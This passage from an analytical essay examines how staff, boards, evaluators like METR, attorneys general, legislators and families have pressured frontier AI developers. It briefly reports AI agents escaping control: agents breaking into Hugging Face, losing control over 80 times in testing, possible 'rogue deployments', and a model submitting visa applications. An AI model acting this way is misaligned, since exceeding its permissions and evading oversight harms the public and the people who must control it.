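| Pause for six months (2023) | Legitimacy, urgency | Very high | A reply |
| Ban superintelligence (2025) | Legitimacy, urgency | Very high | None known |
| Promise to pause if rivals do (London hunger strike, 2025) | Urgency | Low | None at the time |
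| Explain who tested Gemini (2025) | Legitimacy, some power | Low | A reply, then a change with other likely causes |
| Limit surveillance in OpenAI's contract (2026) | Power, legitimacy, urgency | Low | New contract terms |
| Stop or freeze development (street protests, 2025–26) | Urgency | Very high | None known |

The two statements from spring 2023 are the best evidence that developers' support for a warning depends on what it would require them to do. Similar people issued similar warnings two months apart, and the chief executives endorsed the one that required nothing of them.

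But ease can't be the whole explanation, because Google could have named its testers as easily in August 2025 as it did in November. OpenAI, by contrast, rewrote its contract within three days when its own researchers and customers were angry. Developers evidently need a reason to grant even an easy request, and people with some power can give them one. This fits both Frooman's view of power as dependence and the bargaining models.

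Urgency alone did little. Hunger strikers showed the most urgency and got the least from the companies, which is roughly what Mitchell and colleagues predicted for stakeholders whose only attribute is urgency. The cases are a weaker test of the rest of the theory, because we can't tell from a company's silence whether its executives ignored a demand or debated it.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand is harder to explain if high salience leads to concessions. The Pentagon had power over the company, a deadline, and the legitimacy of an elected government's defense department. It threatened a contract worth up to $200 million and then much more. Anthropic surely gave the demand its full attention, and it still refused. Amodei said he could not agree "in good conscience", so conceding would have meant giving up something he believed in. Anthropic may also have expected to gain customers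 and recruits by refusing, and it did gain users.

The pause letter and the street protests failed, which shows that people with little power couldn't get developers to meet a very expensive demand. Their failure is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a developer's key researchers, its computing suppliers or a government made the same demand. No stakeholder with that much power has publicly demanded that a developer stop training for six months.

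## Case records: staff, boards and invited evaluators

Some of the people who could make such a demand already work for the developers. A company can keep operating while people protest outside, but not if the researchers who train its models walk out. Directors have legal authority over the same decisions, and invited evaluators see evidence that protesters do not.

### Why scarce researchers have power

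Demis Hassabis advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disliked what a company was doing. He said there weren't enough researchers to go around, so "researchers individually have a lot of power." Belfield (2020) quotes this remark in *Activism by the AI Community* and uses bargaining power to explain why staff had won several disputes.

Bargaining power here means the ability to make the other side lose something if it doesn't agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own losses. Researchers with other job offers have plenty of it, because they lose little by quitting, while the company loses knowledge that may go to a competitor.

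The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy members of an organization can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. The option of exit makes voice more effective, because managers have more reason to listen to people who could easily go elsewhere.

This power is limited because few technology workers belong to a union that could organize joint action, and it could shrink if automation makes researchers less scarce. Anthropic argued in research published in June 2026 that its Claude models already wrote most of the code added to its codebase (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). For now, though, the people who direct those models may be more valuable than ever.

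### Google's weapons pledge

Staff had their best-known success over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google's involvement became public in March 2018. In April, 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen people reportedly resigned.

In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Staff had won most of what they wanted in about three months. The result ranks at the top of the outcome scale because Google gave up revenue, but the contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, and the Pentagon continued the program with other companies.

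In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a much larger Pentagon cloud contract. It cited its new principles, but also said it lacked some of the required government certifications. Such mixed reasons are common. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examined why organizations abandon AI systems and found that the reasons often have nothing to do with ethics. Employee resistance is one of many factors, along with cost, poor performance and weak support from leaders.

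Academics outside a company can also withhold their cooperation. In April 2018, 50 researchers pledged to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed one of its centers was working on autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said that it would not work on such weapons, though it may never have planned to.

Google removed the pledge from its principles in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the new version, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. The staff of 2018 had won a policy, but nothing stopped later managers from changing it. Two Google employees had anticipated this problem when they organized against a censored search engine for China, writing in an email quoted by Belfield that "individual employees organizing against the latest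 dubious project cannot be our only safeguard."

When Google staff organized again during the 2026 Pentagon dispute, they asked for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, not for the company to stay out of warfare.

### The directors who dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had far more formal power than Google's staff. In 2023 the nonprofit's board controlled the whole company, and no investor could vote the directors out. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

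On Monday Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, announced that it would hire Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced a deal for his return. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the new board.

The directors clearly had the legal authority to choose who ran OpenAI, but they couldn't make anyone work there. Investors were pressing for Altman's return, and staff also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and had broad rights to its technology, so if it had hired OpenAI's staff, it could have continued much of their work.

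Microsoft's offer mattered most because it meant the board could no longer stop development by letting OpenAI collapse. In their letter, the staff accused the directors of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. A board that feared reckless development might accept that outcome if the work stopped. But if OpenAI had collapsed, most of its researchers would have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority.

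The directors also gave staff almost no reason to side with them. That weekend they offered no examples of Altman's alleged dishonesty, and one director, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, signed the staff's letter. In salience theory's terms, the board had legal power but lost much of its legitimacy with the people it depended on.

The law firm WilmerHale, which later investigated for the company, concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The case therefore doesn't show that a board can never stop a frontier developer for the sake of safety. Employees might have reacted differently if the directors had shown them test results and explained why a particular model was too dangerous. A board that wants the ability to stop a developer would need staff support before a crisis. So would Anthropic's trust, because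 the founders could probably overrule it if employees took their side.

The episode is still the most impressive use of staff power at any frontier developer. More than 90% of employees jointly threatened to leave, had other jobs to go to, and won within days. They used that power to restore a chief executive rather than to make the company more cautious.

### What OpenAI's former staff could say

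Staff concerns have less influence if people who leave can't talk about what they saw. On May 17, 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit over safety concerns, had refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

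Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then published company documents that contained that threat, some with his signature. By May 23 OpenAI had told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and was releasing most of them from the promise not to criticize the company.

OpenAI changed its practice within a week, one of the fastest changes in the record. It helped that the demand was easy to meet and the evidence was in writing. The terms also threatened the pay of every employee, including those who had no interest in AI risk, so OpenAI had to worry about its whole workforce and anyone it hoped to hire. AI risk advocates rarely have a cause that affects their colleagues' pay so directly.

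On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said that companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. They wanted companies to commit to four things:

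- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- a culture that allows open criticism;
- no retaliation against people who go public after other channels fail.

OpenAI had just granted most of the first request. It responded to the others by pointing to its existing anonymous hotline and did not adopt the list. The signers probably had more influence on legislators, who later passed whistleblower protections.

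### Leaving, and the case for staying

The industry's most consequential exit was from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who had been its vice president of research (The Singju Post, 2025), founded Anthropic in 2021 with six other former OpenAI employees. They took scarce knowledge with them, but OpenAI didn't slow down, and it soon had another frontier developer as a competitor.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this was worthwhile because a careful company can get the others to follow, which he calls a "race to the top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice.

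If that's true, a recruit can put pressure on a rival company with a five-minute email that makes no threat and gives a specific reason why the company is losing people. Researchers could do the same to Anthropic when they turn down its offers. The only evidence is Amodei's word, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. He also doesn't name a practice or say whether any rival adopted one.

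Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired at Anthropic. Rival companies would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. His larger objection is that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race toward superintelligence. If even the best company's precautions are inadequate, getting everyone to match them would not make up for faster development. Amodei partly agrees, writing that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

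On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. The public post announcing the resignation began, "I resigned from Anthropic today. Neither company is acting responsibly," and got 104 million views, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

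By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Robinson called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

The argument for leaving is strongest for people like Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable. As long as they stay, their work speeds up the development they fear. When a safety researcher leaves, the company loses some of its caution, and the replacement may care less about safety. But safety staff can also make a company look more responsible than it is, and their work may help it release a dangerous model sooner.

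People who stay keep their access to private information, can object to many decisions and can still leave later, while a resignation makes news once. If every worried employee followed Bengio's advice and resigned at different times, the companies could replace them one by one, and the next staff letter would have fewer signers. A joint resignation tied to a specific decision would be much harder for a company to cope with, but no group of safety staff has publicly threatened one.

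Hubinger's reply shows that staff can sometimes criticize an employer openly and keep their jobs, but not that the criticism changes anything. An employee deciding whether to stay should therefore ask what they have changed in the past year, and whether a likely replacement would have done the same. If they can't name anything, they have a weak case for staying on grounds of influence.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

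The largest collective statement on AI risk by developers' staff appeared on July 28, 2026. The signers wrote that the world lacks the tools to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask any company to slow down.

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by early August. The signers included Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an estimate that the first day's signers included 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

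The number of signatures matters less than what the signers want and what they might do if they don't get it, as a comparison with the earlier letters suggests. (The share for Maven assumes that Google had about 85,000 employees in 2018.)

| Letter | Signers | Share of staff | Demand | Threat to quit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | 3,000 | Under 4% | End a contract and never build warfare technology | Not in the letter, but some people resigned | Google let the contract expire and made a pledge that lasted until 2025 |
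| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Over 700 | Over 90% | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | Yes | Altman returned within days under a mostly new board |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | 1,324 | About 4% at three companies | Government support for tools to slow AI | No | Two companies endorsed the letter |

About the same share of staff signed the first and third letters, but only the Maven signers opposed something their employer wanted to do. Executives could sign both the 2026 letter and the 2023 statement on extinction risk without giving anything up.

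Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought mild phrases such as "emerging risks" hid the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and correct, because stronger wording would have drawn fewer signatures. Some signers did want more, including Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive.

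#### Whether the letter moved executives

Less than seven weeks later, Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must slow down. The order of events makes it tempting to credit the letter, but a lot else happened that summer:

- **June.** Anthropic's research on AI systems that help build their successors argued that the world lacked tools to pace the process.
- **July 21.** OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.
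- **July 28.** Staff published "Pacing the Frontier".
- **By July 30.** Altman had said that the break-in forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
- **September 8.** Coxon resigned.
- **September 12.** Amodei called for a slowdown.
- **November 30.** Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model.

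In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that two things convinced him: AI was speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He uses the letter's title for his goal and links to its website, but his reasons don't include the letter or Coxon's resignation, which came only four days earlier. He also writes that slowing down had "made little sense" in 2023, so the original pause letter evidently hadn't persuaded him at the time.

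Even the shared vocabulary is weak evidence for the letter's influence. Anthropic had been writing about pacing since June, so the signers may have taken the idea from the company. Amodei also signed the letter, so it's odd to treat it as outside pressure on him.

Other executives offer a rough comparison. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing from the list of signers. Musk still backed Amodei's September call within days, as did Altman and Hassabis. If staff signatures had moved executives, Musk should have been among the last to respond. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described the leaders of some of the largest AI companies "adding their voices".

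The letter may have made it easier for executives to support a slowdown, an effect that their stated reasons wouldn't reveal. Before July, a chief executive who called for a slowdown risked looking weak to investors and alarming the staff. Afterward, executives knew that more than a thousand people in the industry, including senior scientists at rival companies, wanted a slowdown to be an option. In the bargaining models, this would make it less damaging to concede rather than more damaging to refuse. This is plausible, but nobody has produced a document or a witness showing that it happened.

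Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that by late September both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), and linked this to a series of incidents in which models had misbehaved.

In November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and pointed out that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later models.

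A six-week delay clearly slows a developer down, so it ranks at the top of the outcome scale. Anthropic also delayed without waiting for its competitors, which a simple prisoner's dilemma would not predict. This may be partly because the company also benefits from better security, since a thief could hand its most valuable asset to a rival. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". The delay suggests that a developer whose leaders are worried will sometimes give up weeks voluntarily, but it is not evidence that staff or advocates can make a developer give up months.

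### What evaluators can see

METR, the best-known outside evaluator of frontier models, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It gets more access than any campaigner, and its access has grown.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) drew on both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report about whether Anthropic's models might undermine the company's work. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them hard to shut down.

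Anthropic went further that autumn. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team consists of six people with company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR staff had been working at Anthropic since August 12, a month before Amodei publicly promised to let evaluators in. They conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

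### Who controls the access

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that each company in the assessment could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, so the public might never have known it took part. The companies could also redact that information, though they had no right to approve the report as a whole.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships affected its judgment. It was fairly reluctant to challenge redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, though a campaigner trying to embarrass the worst one would want them.

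Frooman's theory of dependence explains why METR is so careful. A developer can release a model without METR, but METR can't study the developer's private models without permission. METR's leverage comes mainly from its right to publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, and METR may disclose that the company has made redactions.

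METR used that right in November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, especially for people who want AI development to slow down, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

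Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take back. Some of METR's staff are friends with people at AI companies, and it works from a building that hosts employees of those companies. Financial auditors with ties that close might have to step aside. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison of METR to the supervisors whom governments place in banks, since a bank can't remove its supervisor.

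The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer. The criticism of METR's social ties is more complicated, because most experts in a small field know some of the people they evaluate. Independence also matters less if nobody knows how to measure the risk. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for finding out whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, so even a fully independent evaluator would have to rely heavily on judgment.

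### What evaluators have changed

The clearest change METR has won is to the text of an Anthropic report on the risk that AI could automate research. In its May 2026 review, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support the report's claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

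METR agreed, partly because of its own tests, that the risk was very low, so it had no reason to ask Anthropic to withdraw the model. The review improved the argument for a decision that Anthropic had already made.

A disagreement in November could have had larger consequences. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had reached a different view of the threshold, and METR did not publish its own view until months after July. To affect a release, an evaluator has to reach its conclusion while the company can still change its decision.

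No public record shows that a developer canceled or delayed a release because of METR's findings. Evaluators could have had this effect privately, and a company might fix a problem before METR writes about it. But METR has had access to several developers for years and can publish its conclusions, so there would probably be some public evidence of a major success.

METR may have had more influence on what executives believe. Amodei gave the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two reasons for slowing down, and he linked to METR's investigation of it. He would have known about the break-in anyway, but METR supplied much of the public evidence about how the agents had cooperated. If that evidence contributed to Anthropic's slowdown, METR's investigation of a competitor's accident had more effect than its reviews of Anthropic's own models are known to have had.

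## Case records: pressure through governments, courts and investors

Advocates with a legitimate and urgent claim but no power, whom salience theory calls dependent stakeholders, look for allies with legal authority or money. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, but it has no such control over an attorney general. A sympathetic official also needs authority over the particular decision, so advocates usually have to turn a fear about AI into a claim under an existing law or persuade legislators to write a new one.

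### OpenAI's restructuring

Charity law gave advocates an unusually good way to pressure OpenAI. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. Because OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, Attorney General Kathy Jennings represented "all of humanity" in her review of the company's recapitalization (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The other frontier developers aren't charities, so advocates can't use this route against them.

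In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a public benefit corporation would run its business. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and work on health care, education and science. On April 9, 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Two weeks later more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*).

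Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI explain how its restructuring would serve its mission, and to stop the restructuring so that the nonprofit stayed in control. The signers relied heavily on OpenAI's own statements. Altman had told Congress in 2023 that nonprofit control and limits on investors' profits kept the company focused on its mission, so the signers asked why these safeguards had become obstacles a year later.

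OpenAI dropped the plan on May 5, 12 days after the letter. The timing makes the signers look more influential than they were, because Jennings had opened her review in October 2024 in response to news of the plan. Her office says OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. The campaigners may have strengthened the legal case and made it politically easier to act.

OpenAI's directors also had their own reason to keep the nonprofit in control, because Elon Musk was suing the company and had made an unsolicited bid for it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting powers, possibly to fend off a takeover.

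The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI needed to finish its restructuring. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it soon. It argued that without more capital it would lose to richer companies with no charitable mission. But investors did not require the nonprofit's removal. Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us," according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Refusing the attorneys general could have cost OpenAI billions of dollars, much more than agreeing did.

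The table compares the final terms with the safeguards critics wanted to keep. OpenAI uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

| Safeguard | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit controls the company | No | Appoints directors and can block releases on safety grounds |
| Mission comes before profit | No | Only on safety and security |
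| Attorneys general can enforce the mission | No | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and 20 agreed terms |
| Most directors are independent | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Cap on investors' profits | Not mentioned | No |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Not mentioned | No |
| OpenAI will stop competing and help if a careful rival is close to AGI | Not mentioned | Yes, as a published principle |

Critics thus kept most of what concerned safety decisions and lost most of what concerned money and ownership. The commitment in the last row is weaker than it looks. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish the charter containing it, but *Not For Private Gain* points out that it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

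One financial term could work against caution. The nonprofit gets extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives the people who can halt a release a reason to favor growth.

Bonta also had interests the critics didn't share. The first term in California's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the preamble mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits. Still, he won 21 days' notice of major changes to the nonprofit's rights, the right to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and quarterly access to senior executives.

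Not For Private Gain called the result a "substantial improvement" on the original plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's mission. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics thought the deal was full of holes. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), Musk's lawyer said the attorneys general could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct with a hasty agreement.

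### State laws

Legislators can regulate every developer at once, which matters when each company fears that caution will help its competitors. California nearly enacted a strong law, SB 1047, in 2024. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and Encode, a youth-led AI policy group. In California, sponsors help write a bill and promote it.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill could drive researchers out of California. Anthropic asked for changes, particularly to stop the state from penalizing companies before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of those changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest models whether or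 not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended more transparency. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which Encode also sponsored. In December New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

| Requirement | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
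|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Hire outside auditors | Yes | No | No |
| Be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | No |

New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing dangerously risky models, but it was dropped in negotiations with Governor Hochul. The maximum fine for a first violation also fell from $10 million to $1 million.

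The requirements that survived were easy for developers to meet. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it would formalize what several developers already did. OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies as compliant if they had made similar commitments to the federal government or under the European code of practice. Such requirements can still be useful, since a company can quietly abandon a voluntary framework but not a legally required one. SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which was one of the main concerns in the "Right to Warn" letter.

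Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. A demand for outside audits had failed in another state two years earlier, so advocates have a reason to keep bill text ready after a defeat. They haven't had similar success with the power to block a release.

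It is hard to say how much of this the advocates caused. They drafted text, found sponsors and stayed involved after the veto, which nobody else had much reason to do. But Newsom's experts gave the weaker version legitimacy that the advocates couldn't, and the developers had already made it easier to accept by publishing frameworks.

### Families in court

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls, which it introduced before the end of September.

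OpenAI changed its practice in about five weeks, though the family wasn't the only source of pressure. In September, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI about the safety of young users while they were still deciding whether to allow its restructuring, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots. California's memorandum with OpenAI includes a term on reducing risks to teenagers. The family benefited from the leverage that the restructuring had given the attorneys general.

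OpenAI denied responsibility for the death. It told the court that the teenager had violated its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

Families won a bigger concession from Character.AI, a smaller company whose users chat with fictional characters. The mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued it in October 2024, and other families followed. In November 2025 the company stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It gave up some users by doing so, but it had said that minors made up less than a tenth of its users.

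AI risk advocates had warned about extinction for much longer and had won less. One reason is that courts generally require a plaintiff to show an actual or imminent injury. A bereaved family can show one and produce the conversations as evidence, but someone who expects a catastrophe in 2030 usually can't sue over it.

Sympathy may also matter. In a 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, people gave about twice as much to help one named child as to help millions described with statistics. However, a large replication published in 2023 found no such effect, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the legal one.

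The cost of the remedy probably matters more than either. OpenAI could add parental controls without delaying its next model, and the controls might reduce its losses in future lawsuits. Slowing development would be expensive even if the advocates asking for it had a sympathetic plaintiff.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

The break-in at Hugging Face gave officials a past event to cite alongside the forecasts. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta's office began investigating after the attack and sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Bonta argues that the company is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the public. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

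The nuisance claim matters because it lets Bonta argue about future victims as well as past ones. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes the complaint's warning that any product relying on a computer or internet connection could be at risk if OpenAI loses control of its agents again. AI risk advocates had given similar warnings for years, but now an official with subpoena power was making the argument in court.

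Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. *The New York Times* had reported in September that OpenAI's executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacks (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Employees who fail to persuade their managers may still influence the company later, because a written warning can help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about the danger.

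According to the complaint, OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. A year earlier, OpenAI had agreed to meet with Bonta's office regularly and give it "timely information about its operations." If the accusation is right, those meetings were a poor substitute for a legal power to demand documents, and even subpoenas didn't get Bonta everything he wanted.

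OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem every major developer has found. It said it had published detailed reports, including independent ones, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. These measures and its pause in training came before the lawsuit, so the suit can't have caused them, although the investigation might have influenced some. A court order could go further by requiring safeguards that slow the company down.

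### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). According to Basu, the one-page document describes four layers of checks on each company, including outside reviews and supervision by independent directors. Trump called it "morally binding," but it sets no consequences for companies that ignore it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

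The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to a timetable with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company should do:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** put minimum internal standards in place for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

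No date says when the auditors must finish. On the outcome scale, all of this was still a promise in early December.

Incidents explain the timing of government action better than advocates' campaigns do. The same administration had rescinded the previous president's AI order and shown little interest in safety rules, even though advocates kept asking for them. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first action also followed an incident, in which an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing.

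Advocates had more influence on what the accord contains. The News International notes that state and federal draft rules had already called for internal controls and outside auditors. SB 1047's supporters had wanted audits two years earlier. When officials suddenly needed a response, these ideas were available and familiar to the companies. But some developers already used outside evaluators, so officials might have copied existing practice even if no advocate had proposed an audit.

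Rivalry with China helps explain what the accord leaves out. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that the whole administration agreed "we need to win." Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety around the time he announced the accord, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The accord offers no international agreement to slow AI down, which a new campaign called Team Human wanted (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

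Besides China, disagreement within the Trump administration is an obstacle. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, quietly encouraged some oversight. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worried that regulation could slow development or reduce competition among developers. Kupor argued that fixed rules would quickly become obsolete.

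Kupor and other officials also think the voluntary system has some legal force. If an auditor tells a company's board about a serious danger and the company tells investors something else, shareholders may be able to sue. That could make executives take an audit seriously, but it doesn't protect the public from dangerous models, because a company could avoid a lawsuit by disclosing the danger to investors and carrying on.

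### What shareholders can do

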